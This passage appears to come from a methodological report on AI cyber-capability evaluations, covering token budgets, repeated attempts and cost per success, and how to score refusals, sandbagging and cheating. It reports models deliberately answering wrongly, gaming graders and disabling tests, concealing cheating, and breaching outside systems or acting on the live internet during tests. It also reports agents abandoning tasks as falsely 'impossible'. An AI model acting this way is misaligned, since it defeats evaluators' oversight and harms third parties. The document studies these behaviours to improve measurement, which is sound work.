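The way runs end also limits what a larger budget can achieve. In one of McFadyen and colleagues' two conditions, the system was told whether each submission was correct, and a separate model stopped any run that submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, 64.7% of runs succeeded, 30.3% were stopped for repetition and 5.0% ran out of tokens. Under those rules, more tokens alone could have raised the success rate to 69.7% at most. On Terminal-Bench,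 where 65.8% succeeded and 13.2% ran out of tokens, the maximum was 79.0%.

### What larger budgets have bought

In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published a study of how hacking scores change when the limits on each run are much higher than usual. Each ran part of its private test suite on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the earlier part of a run to fit in the model's memory.

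According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Newer models gained more than older ones. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold.

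The study covers only hacking, and AISI says it cannot separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. The study also had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, so the curves could shift with more data. Cost was not the main obstacle to longer runs, since AISI's runs averaged about $10 each and never reached $60, although the total grows quickly with many tasks and repeats.

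Longer limits had a more mixed effect on the technical tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. *Benchmarks as Software* extended the time limits to up to 32 times their original length. At the original limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Most of this gap closed with more time, so it was mainly due to Terminus-2 being slower. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

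Some smaller models, including Gemma 4 31B, solved more tasks with more time but then levelled off. Most of the systems tested had almost no timeouts at the longest limit, so they had failed almost all of their unsolved tasks without running out of time. A capped run could not have shown this. The small Qwen 3.5 models still had some timeouts, so their plateaus are less certain.

McFadyen and colleagues, mostly at AISI, compared several fields under the same rules. The table shows how much higher the average score was with the experiment's budget than with the largest budget evaluators usually allow.

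| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (technical tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

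The small gains on software partly reflect a high starting point. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget goes from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench scores barely moved even when the budget grew several hundredfold. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If so, larger budgets may raise scores less on written biology questions than on hacking tasks, but none of these benchmarks tests dangerous biological knowledge.

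McFadyen and colleagues tested whether a curve had levelled off by comparing the score at the cap with the score at half the cap. They called the remaining growth weak if the score rose by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. On AISI's hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens.

METR's original study of time horizons says that its token limits were high enough for success rates to reach a plateau, and METR staff check this for each new model. AISI cites METR's results as a sign that the gains in hacking may not extend to all software tasks. But a plateau for one model does not guarantee one for the next, and METR warns in a note that the score at the plateau is undefined if the curve keeps rising.

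A low token cap reduces success on long tasks first. AISI found that, across 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a human expert would take. For the best recent models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated time horizon for hacking at 80% reliability from about 2 hours to about 14.

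AISI nevertheless uses the 2.5 million cap for its published trend. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without a cap, the newest models succeed too often for a time horizon to be calculated. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and all six on every attempt without it. A low cap is reasonable for comparing models over time, but AISI states that it understates what they can do. A safety team would therefore be misled if it treated these figures as an upper limit on ability.

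### Budgets on the cyber ranges

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated company networks that an agent has to break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so F(b) at 10 million tokens would have been zero for every model.

A version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten. NIST reports one success in ten for the open-weight model Kimi K3 at the same limit. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. AISI said in May that performance would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

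Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards disabled, succeeded in "every completed run", whereas all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts failed. The result for the Astra models is a conditional success rate, while the result for Sol is a raw one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's result as 12 successes in 12 attempts, which is equivalent to AISI's result only if every attempt finished.

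Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Thesis9 mentions a set-up error that gave the model a head start. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, so the budget is unlikely to be much of a barrier for this model.

### Extending the curve

Because long runs are expensive, AISI is working on ways to predict their results from shorter ones. The obvious method, continuing the logarithmic trend, can eventually give impossible rates. In the invented log, only 90 of the 170 runs could ever succeed under the same rules, so the rate cannot go above 52.9%. A fivefold increase in the budget added 11.8 percentage points, so continuing the trend would give 47.1% at 50 million tokens and 58.8% at 250 million. The gains must shrink at some point, but the data up to ten million tokens don't show where.

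We also can't tell from the shape of the curve why successes become rarer. Suppose half the tasks are impossible, and each further million tokens gives a 20% chance of success on the other half. In the first million tokens, 10% of runs succeed. In the tenth million, only 2.4% of the runs that haven't yet succeeded do. The rate falls because most of the solvable tasks have already been solved, not because any run has become less productive. But the curve could look similar if the agents were getting lost in their own work.

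Zhao proves a result of this kind for METR's curves, which plot success against the time a human needs. Many of these curves are equally consistent with a risk of failure that rises, falls or stays constant during a task, because differences between tasks can produce the same shape. Testing more tasks once each would not distinguish these possibilities. Running the same task repeatedly can help, but Zhao's method also assumes, among other things, that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task.

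The distinction matters to an attacker because starting again should help if agents get lost, but achieves nothing if the remaining tasks are impossible for the system.

### Several attempts at the same task

An attacker who fails once can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

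With p at 10%, five attempts give 41%. Evaluators call this measure pass@k.

Putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula overstates the result when p varies between tasks. Suppose p is 20% for half the tasks and zero for the rest. The average is still 10%, but five attempts now solve 33.6% of tasks. With unlimited attempts, the share solved approaches 50%, whereas the formula with the average rate approaches 100%.

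Real tasks differ a great deal in how often an agent solves them. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average would be 50%. The formula would then give 97% as the share of tasks solved within five attempts, but the true figure would be 66%. Zhao cites a related finding that, across METR's data, every run of a task by the same agent had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

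Evaluators should therefore calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. If a task has n runs and c successes, the usual estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With one success in ten runs and k equal to 5, the estimate is 50%, because half of all groups of five include the successful run. The method needs at least k runs of each task, so six runs are too few to estimate the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts.

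Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the successful attempt. It therefore suits a break-in better than a written protocol, as does the rule that counts any correct submission.

### One long run or several short ones

A budget of ten million tokens allows one run of ten million tokens or five runs of two million. The single run succeeds with probability F(10 million). For one task, if the five short runs are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − F(2 million))^5.

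In the invented log, the single long run has a success rate of 35.3%. Five short runs would solve 73.8% of tasks if every task had the same 23.5% chance of success in each run, but only 23.5% if the system always solved some tasks and never solved the others. The log doesn't show how the successes were spread over the tasks, so we can't tell from it which plan is better.

McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison by dividing a fixed number of tokens among one, two, five or ten runs. On average across models, ten shorter runs beat one long run on all five benchmarks they tested.

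| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The advantage of splitting the budget into short runs was large for questions that the model can answer in one go. On the other three benchmarks, it was small and appeared only near the largest budgets, because each short run needs enough tokens to make progress. Newer models also gained less from the split. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run.

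joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, argues that a single attempt typically levels off over time, but that a larger number of short, independent attempts can easily match the same performance. This is plausible for tasks that fit into a short run. The Last Ones is a clear exception. A budget of 100 million tokens has been enough for several models to complete it in one run, but ten runs of 10 million would all have stopped short of the 30 million that AISI found necessary.

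An evaluation can underestimate an attacker who tries repeatedly if it reports only single runs, or one who lets each run continue longer if it reports only many short runs.

### The price of a success

Irregular proposes pricing repeated attempts by their expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. If a run costs $1 and 1% of runs succeed, a success costs $100 on average. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that a 1% success rate sounds harmless but a $100 price doesn't.

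In one of Irregular's own challenges, a model had to exploit a misused cryptographic scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. In another, it had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at an average of $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. A successful run cost only $7.15, but failed runs were expensive because they usually continued to the limit of 1,000 turns.

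The price therefore depends on the cap. The ten runs described earlier, with successes at 2, 4 and 8 million tokens, show how.

| Cap (tokens per run) | Tokens used by all ten runs | Successes | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 20 million | 1 | 20 million |
| 4 million | 34 million | 2 | 17 million |
| 8 million | 50 million | 3 | 16.7 million |
| 10 million | 56 million | 3 | 18.7 million |

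AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on subsets of their difficult challenges. As the cap rose, the number of tokens used per success first fell because more runs succeeded, then rose because the runs that still failed used more tokens. AISI suggests looking for the cap where this number is lowest when choosing a budget. An attacker who can retry should abandon each unsuccessful run at that cap, but a higher cap may still reveal tasks that the system can solve only in longer runs.

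Irregular recommends the measure for attackers with limited money who can try many targets, lose little by failing and need only an occasional success. For them, cost may be the main obstacle. The measure also lets evaluators notice when a model is no more skilled than its predecessor but much cheaper. If an attack that used to cost $100,000 now costs $1,000, more people can afford it even though the success rate is the same. Prices change quickly, so Irregular suggests giving token counts alongside dollar amounts.

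The average cost per success can hide a wide spread. With a 1% success rate and a cost of $1 per run, an attacker who spends $100 has a 63% chance of at least one success, and needs to spend about $300 in total for a 95% chance.

Differences between tasks cause a larger problem. Suppose runs cost $1, and the success rate is 2% on half the targets and zero on the other half. The total cost divided by the number of successes is still $100. That is the right price for somebody who attacks all the targets equally and doesn't care which attack succeeds. Somebody who wants one particular target will pay $50 on average if it is vulnerable to the system, and will never succeed if it is not. Evaluators can make this difference clear by reporting the cost for each task.

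The estimate is also very uncertain when successes are rare. A rate of 4.16% is about one success in 24 runs. If Irregular ran that challenge only 24 times, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 21%, and the price of a success anywhere from about $190 to $38,000.

Cost per success can't be calculated when no run succeeds, because that would mean dividing by zero. Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before stopping, because a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. Evaluators can also estimate a rough lower limit on the expected cost per success. If none of n runs succeeds, and n is more than a few dozen, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The expected cost per success is then at least a third of the money spent so far, or about $3,300 for the $10,000 task. This limit applies only to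 runs with the same cap, since a longer run might succeed where these failed.

Finally, the measure assumes that a failed attempt leaves the attacker free to try again. Irregular accepts that it does not suit a state attacking a closely watched system, or any other case in which failure alerts the defenders. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the attacker shut out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then only about 9%, however much money the attacker has. If each attempt succeeded 50% of the time, the chance would be 91%. The success rate of a single attempt matters much more here than its price. Evaluators would also need to know how often failures get noticed. AISI described its ranges as having no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so at that time they could not supply this figure.

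## How should refusals, deliberate underperformance and cheating be counted?

Whether a model refuses, fails on purpose (called sandbagging) or cheats depends on the task and how the model responds to it, whereas a lost connection can end any run. Statisticians would call these behaviours informative, because the runs that contain them would probably have succeeded at a different rate from the others. For example, a model may refuse the most dangerous tasks, or cheat when a task is too hard to solve honestly. Evaluators therefore cannot treat such runs as random losses, and each way of counting them measures something different.

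| Behaviour | Count the run as a failure | Leave the run out | Test again under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | How often does the released system do the harmful task? | How often does it succeed at requests it accepts? | How often would it succeed without safeguards? |
| Deliberate underperformance | How often does it succeed when it may suspect a test? | How often does it succeed when it seems to be trying? | How often would it succeed if it always tried? |
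| Cheating | How often does it succeed within the rules when a shortcut is available? | How often does it succeed when it keeps to the rules? | How often would it succeed if the shortcut were closed? |

In the clinical framework, counting these runs as failures is a composite strategy, and the questions about changed conditions are hypothetical ones.

### What the product does and what the model can do

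A refusal is an observed failure of the released product, but it does not show what the model could do for someone who removed or bypassed the safeguards.

Kirgis and colleagues make a similar distinction about token caps in a footnote. If a benchmark is meant to measure an agent's general ability to carry out cyberattacks, a cap that stops the agent too early threatens internal validity, because the score may not reflect that ability. If the benchmark is meant to measure one combination of model, scaffold and budget, the cap threatens external validity, because the score may be accurate but not apply to other combinations. By the same reasoning, scoring refusals as failures distorts a test of ability. It is correct in a test of the released product, but the result may not hold for an attacker who has found a way around the safeguards.

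In the invented log, 20 runs ended in a refusal. Suppose the laboratory repeats those 20 attempts using a version of the model without safeguards, with a budget of ten million tokens each, and six succeed. Adding these to the released model's 60 successes at the larger budget gives 66 out of 170, or 38.8%, compared with 35.3% when refusals counted as failures.

Outside evaluators can sometimes get such a version. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version.

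A version without safeguards is a different system from the released model, so its results are useful to the extent that they reflect the released model's underlying ability. Switching off a separate filter leaves the model unchanged. But to avoid trained refusals, the laboratory has to use an earlier version or train the model further, and either could change how well it hacks.

Evaluators can check for this by giving both versions tasks that neither refuses. The released model in the example solved the task in 60 of the 150 runs it did not refuse, or 40%. If the other version also solves about 40% of those tasks, the two are probably similar in skill. If it solves 60%, the released model may have been holding back without refusing, or the extra training may have taught the other version something new. The 38.8% would then mix results from two rather different systems.

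The hypothetical question of what a model could do without safeguards is more realistic when attackers can easily get such a version. Anyone with enough skill can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, so the version without them is close to what an attacker would use. For a closed model, an attacker would have to steal the weights or find a wording that gets past the refusals, and an awkward wording might make the model perform worse.

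Retesting only the refused runs can also bias the rate if refusals come late. Suppose the version without safeguards has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, and the released version behaves identically except that it always refuses at the last step of a successful attack. In 100 attempts, the released version produces about 50 failures and 50 refusals. Rerunning only the 50 refused attempts on the version without safeguards produces about 25 successes, for a rate of 25%. Running all 100 attempts on that version gives a rate of about 50%. A laboratory that has a version without safeguards should therefore run the whole evaluation on it.

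Such tests need strong containment. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's report on a hacking evaluation in July 2026, run with safety filters off. Across 122 attempts, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The agents did not succeed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

### Refusals hidden in the log

Evaluators have to find refusals before they can count them. In an earlier study, AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model made ten attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks. One model, which AISI calls B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. The transcripts of those attempts ran to about 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that".

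B4 usually entered this sentence into the tool for submitting answers, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 runs. A run ended only when the model found the flag, filled its context window (the amount of text it can process at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. A ledger based on the recorded endings would therefore have listed these refusals as runs that hit a limit after many wrong answers. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had not attempted.

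AISI calls these hard refusals. In a soft refusal, the model starts work and later stops engaging. It may claim that the task is impossible, ask the user for help or tell the user what to do next. On ten tasks that no model solved, three of the models wrote messages like these 20% to 60% of the time. Some of these models may have had no other approaches to try. AISI notes that it cannot tell from its data which problems would disappear with different prompts or a different scaffold.

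The search method also affects what is found. A keyword search found a usage-policy warning in 31% of the transcripts from B5, one of the newest models. A language model that AISI used to scan the messages from a sample of tasks flagged almost nothing from B5.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build a more careful refusal scanner. Its example uses Cybench, the benchmark of hacking challenges, with ten runs of each of its 40 tasks and a cap of 2.5 million tokens per run. When scores were unexpectedly low, the researchers read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents that called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed refusals in other words, so the researchers had a language model read whole transcripts and sort them into four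 classes.

| Class | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| No refusal | Makes an earnest attempt at the task |
| Partial refusal | Refuses at some point but makes meaningful progress |
| Indirect refusal | Avoids the task without openly refusing |
| Critical refusal | Keeps refusing and never attempts the task |

In a check on 400 samples, the scanner chose the right class 99.0% of the time. For detecting whether there had been any refusal, its F1 score was 0.998 (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and has a maximum of 1). A single researcher supplied the reference labels, which Dubois and colleagues justify by saying that refusals are fairly easy to recognise.

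The check also revealed agents that abandoned a task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the container was faulty. Dubois and colleagues then widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include abandoning a task as unsolvable. An agent that has honestly failed to find a flaw can now get the same label as one that is avoiding the work. In the invented log, this rule could move runs from "finished with a wrong answer" to "refused". A test of ability would then count those runs as unknown outcomes instead of known failures.

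Dubois and colleagues had the scanner read to the end instead of stopping at the first refusal because some refusals are only partial. If an agent refuses at first but then complies and solves the task, the run counts as a success whichever question the evaluators are asking, because an attacker would have got what they wanted. If the agent complies and then fails, the run counts as a failure in a test of the released product, but a test of ability should repeat it without safeguards, since the refusal may have used up tokens or kept the agent from trying its best approach.

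Scaffolds can also turn refusals into compliance. AISI's scaffold told the model to continue whenever it replied without calling a tool. A refusal rate measured this way may be lower than the rate for a user who stops after the first refusal.

Data cleaning can remove refusals before anyone looks for them. Dubois and colleagues filtered out incomplete runs when they built their database. If a provider's safety filter ends a run with an error, a step like this could delete the run before the scanner reads it.

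### Finished runs that do not measure ability

A model that underperforms on purpose can finish every run. Kirgis and colleagues quote written reasoning in which o3, an older OpenAI model, described a risk of being penalised for doing too well on physics questions and concluded, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly".

A high completion rate does not rule out deliberate underperformance. If a model finishes all 200 runs and solves 40, its raw and conditional success rates are both 20%, and so are the worst-case bounds, because every outcome is known. But the model might have been able to solve 100 of the tasks and failed 60 of those on purpose.

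So far, we have assumed that the 60 wrong answers in the invented log were genuine failures. If 12 of them were deliberate, counting them as successes would raise the success rate with the larger budget and without refusals from 38.8% to 45.9% (78 out of 170).

Scoring a refusal as a failure at least measures the danger of the released product correctly, because the model will probably refuse real users too. But a model that deliberately does badly because it suspects a test may do its best for a real attacker, so scoring those runs as failures understates both the product's danger and the model's ability.

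METR recently observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. A model that suspects it is being tested may not deliberately underperform, and the bad behaviour METR describes in this model was mainly cheating and concealment. But METR warns that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

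A model's reasoning may not show whether it cheated or deliberately underperformed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. They could also underperform without mentioning it.

Odd patterns in the scores can hint at deliberate underperformance. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at cases where a model solves much harder tasks but fails easier ones. Evaluators can also train a copy of the model briefly on correct solutions to similar tasks. If its success rate rises more than a few examples could plausibly explain, the model probably already had the ability.

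But such patterns can have innocent causes. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that almost no agent solved, or that the more capable agents failed more often, on tau-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which agents act as customer service staff. The benchmark was at fault, because 25 of its 50 tasks had errors or ambiguities, such as an official answer that contradicted the airline's own policy. Excluding those tasks raised the share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models.

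The score nearly doubled, from 20.8% to 40.0%, because excluding 25 of the 50 tasks halved the denominator. The number of tasks solved hardly changed (10.4 before and 10 after), because agents hardly ever passed an excluded task in all five attempts, although they may have passed some single attempts. The 40.0% fairly describes performance on the sound tasks, but nobody knows how the agents would do on repaired versions of the others.

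### How to count a cheat

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how evaluators built it. They distinguish solution contamination, where the model finds the answer in a place it should not have had access to, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring software without doing the intended work.

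| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of runs solved by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

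These logs are from models no newer than GPT-5. In AISI's July 2026 study, every model tried to cheat on hacking tasks at least some of the time. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the study covered five models, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs.

Models try to cheat much more often than they succeed. CAISI found that every model it checked on Cybench had tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and none of the guesses were right. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes that no successful cheating has affected its published results. A model that tries to cheat and fails can still solve the task legitimately in the same run, so evaluators need to record whether the cheating produced the answer.

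When cheating works, it usually ends the run. In one CVE-Bench task, the model was supposed to exploit a flaw by sending a request that would trap the server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. That ended the task, so the run didn't show whether GPT-4o could have exploited the flaw. Counting such runs first as failures and then as successes gives worst-case bounds on how often a system would succeed without the shortcut.

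METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much estimates can differ depending on how cheating is counted. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, in three ways.

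| Runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | |

Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and it says on its time-horizon page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, but this ranking depends on METR's usual rule. METR still judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark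 scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The most accurate rule depends on when a model cheats. Suppose every honest attempt has a 50% chance of success, and cheating always works. One model cheats only after its honest attempt has failed. Another cheats from the start in a random half of its runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Cheats only after failing | Cheats from the start in half of runs |
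|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% | 25% |
| Leave out | 100% | 50% |
| Count as successes | 100% | 75% |
| Close the shortcut and rerun only these | 75% | 50% |
| Close the shortcut and rerun everything | 50% | 50% |

Counting cheating as failure gives the correct rate for the first model but half the true rate for the second. Rerunning only the runs with cheating gives the first model a second chance at tasks it has already failed. Closing the shortcut and rerunning everything works for both models, as long as the fix does not make the task harder and the model does not find another shortcut. If a full rerun is too expensive, the transcripts may show whether the model made an honest attempt before cheating.

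CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding affected runs when cheating is rare and automatically marking them as failures when it is common. Discarding does little harm at the 0.3% cheating rate CAISI found on Cybench, because the choice of rule can change the success rate by only 0.3 percentage points. At a cheating rate of 4.8%, the choice could determine whether a model crosses a capability threshold. Marking the runs as failures is then the least cautious option for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because it gives the lowest success rate.

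CAISI also recommends closing loopholes and stating the rules clearly in the prompt. It now runs coding tests offline, while in hacking tests it lets models install packages and visit a list of approved websites. CAISI warns that rules can be too strict. Its old CVE-Bench prompt forbade looking up any additional information about the vulnerability, although human researchers would often download the target's source code to study it.

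### When the shortcut is itself dangerous

Some people would object that a forbidden shortcut is still a success, because real attackers do not follow an evaluator's rules and a model that breaks into the scoring system has shown that it can break into a system. Kirgis and colleagues discuss a general version of this objection, which they call "a win is a win". They reply that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in practice, so evaluators have to ask whether the agent would still succeed after a small change in the scaffold or the environment.

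For dangerous capabilities, that reply supports the objection in some cases and defeats it in others. A model that finds a walkthrough for an old competition challenge has not shown that it could attack a new target with no walkthrough. Crashing a server with random data, however, might work just as well outside the test. The crash counts as a success if the estimand is the ability to take a server offline, but not if it is the ability to exploit a particular flaw.

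CAISI's *Background* defines cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of how the model understood the rules. It adds that shortcuts make comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of the instructions. Fairness matters for a leaderboard, but a safety team has less reason to care about it, because a model that looks for shortcuts may be more useful to an attacker.

Some shortcuts are more alarming than the tasks they bypass. Axios' *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* reports that OpenAI agents breached the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test, found test answers and tried to manipulate the scoring system to avoid detection. Counting those runs as failures would discard the evaluation's strongest evidence of hacking ability, but counting them as ordinary successes would credit the agents with solving tasks they had not solved. Evaluators can avoid both errors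 by describing such shortcuts and counting them as a separate outcome.

A separate record is useful even when the shortcut fails. AISI once gave a model a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible, so the task's success rate could only have been zero. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have worked against a less secure system.

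## Which rate suits which decision?

The invented log gives five success rates for one model. Suppose, as before, that the laboratory's capability threshold is a 25% success rate.

| What the rate measures | Tokens per run | Result | Threshold of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in all runs started (raw success rate) | 2 million | 20% | Not reached |
| Success without infrastructure faults | 2 million | 23.5% | Not reached |
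| Success without infrastructure faults | 10 million | 35.3% | Reached |
| Success without faults or safeguards | 10 million | 38.8% | Reached |
| Success among finished runs only (conditional success rate) | 2 million | 40% | Reached |

The same model is on one side of the threshold or the other depending on which quantity the laboratory estimates.

The conditional rate is the highest of the five, but that does not make it a safe choice for a cautious laboratory. Its closeness to the 38.8% in this log is a coincidence. With more tokens and no safeguards, the success rate could have been anywhere from 23.5% (if none of the 50 capped runs and 20 refusals had succeeded) to 64.7% (if all had), and the conditional rate would still have been 40%.

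The conditional rate is also easy to lower. If the laboratory tells the model to submit its best guess before its tokens run out, and all the guesses are wrong, the 50 capped runs count as finished and the conditional rate falls to 40 out of 150, or 26.7%. If the software also logs the 20 refusals as wrong answers, which could easily happen when the model types them into the answer tool, the rate falls to 23.5%. The model is now below the threshold, although its ability has not changed. A large gap between the conditional and raw rates is a good reason to investigate the unfinished runs, but a laboratory should not base a safety decision on the conditional rate.

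The choice among the other rates should follow from the decision. The table gives a main, or primary, estimand for each of five decisions.

| Decision | Primary estimand | Result in the invented log |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out that the model has reached the threshold | Success rate without faults or safeguards, at the largest budget a relevant attacker might use | 38.8% at 10 million tokens |
| Show that it has reached the threshold | Success rate in any one set-up that an attacker could reproduce, with unknown outcomes counted as failures | 33% at 10 million tokens |
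| Release the model with safeguards on | Success rate of the released product for a persistent user, without the evaluator's faults | At least 35.3% at 10 million tokens |
| Compare models or track progress | Success rate on the same tasks within the same budget, without faults | 23.5% at 2 million tokens |
| Estimate what an attacker could do for a given sum | Chance of at least one success on a target for that sum | 35.3% for one run of 10 million tokens |

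### Ruling out a capability and showing one

Evaluators can show that a model has reached a capability threshold by finding one set-up, within an attacker's reach, in which the model succeeds often enough. To rule this out, they have to argue that no such set-up exists. They can't test every set-up, so they should test the strongest one they can build and check whether the upper end of the uncertainty range for the model's success rate is below the threshold.

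AISI similarly wants policymakers and developers to have accurate estimates of a model's ceiling instead of its score at one fixed budget. That is the right aim for ruling out a danger. But if the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the ceiling is unknown, and the laboratory can only rule out the capability up to a stated budget.

A simpler test is enough to show that a model has reached the threshold. In the invented log, the model succeeded in 66 of the 200 runs after the laboratory raised the budget and retested the refusals without safeguards. Counting all 30 lost runs as failures gives a success rate of 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 40%. Even the lower end is above the threshold, provided the version without safeguards is no more skilled than the original.

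With 200 independent runs whose outcomes are all known, evaluators could rule out a true rate of 25% (at the same 95% level) if the model succeeded at most 37 times, and they could show a rate above 25% if it succeeded at least 63 times. Because of sampling error, 38 to 62 successes would support neither conclusion. The original log's 40 successes fall in this range, so the 20% rate would not rule out the capability even if every unfinished run really was a failure. The range would be wider if the evaluators ran the same few tasks many times and wanted to draw conclusions about other tasks.

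OpenAI's model Astra was recently in this intermediate position. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the upcoming model had "Critical" hacking ability, the higher of its two thresholds. Although it had only preliminary evaluations and expert assessments, it tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet them. On 1 September, after further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have worked with Astra under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

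Relying on upper limits would put every model over every threshold if evaluators used only the original log, where the worst-case bounds for success without any interruptions are 20% and 70%. Critics could object to upper limits for this reason, but evaluators can narrow the range. Once they have resumed the capped runs and retested the refusals, only the 30 faults remain unknown, and the bounds are 33% and 48%.

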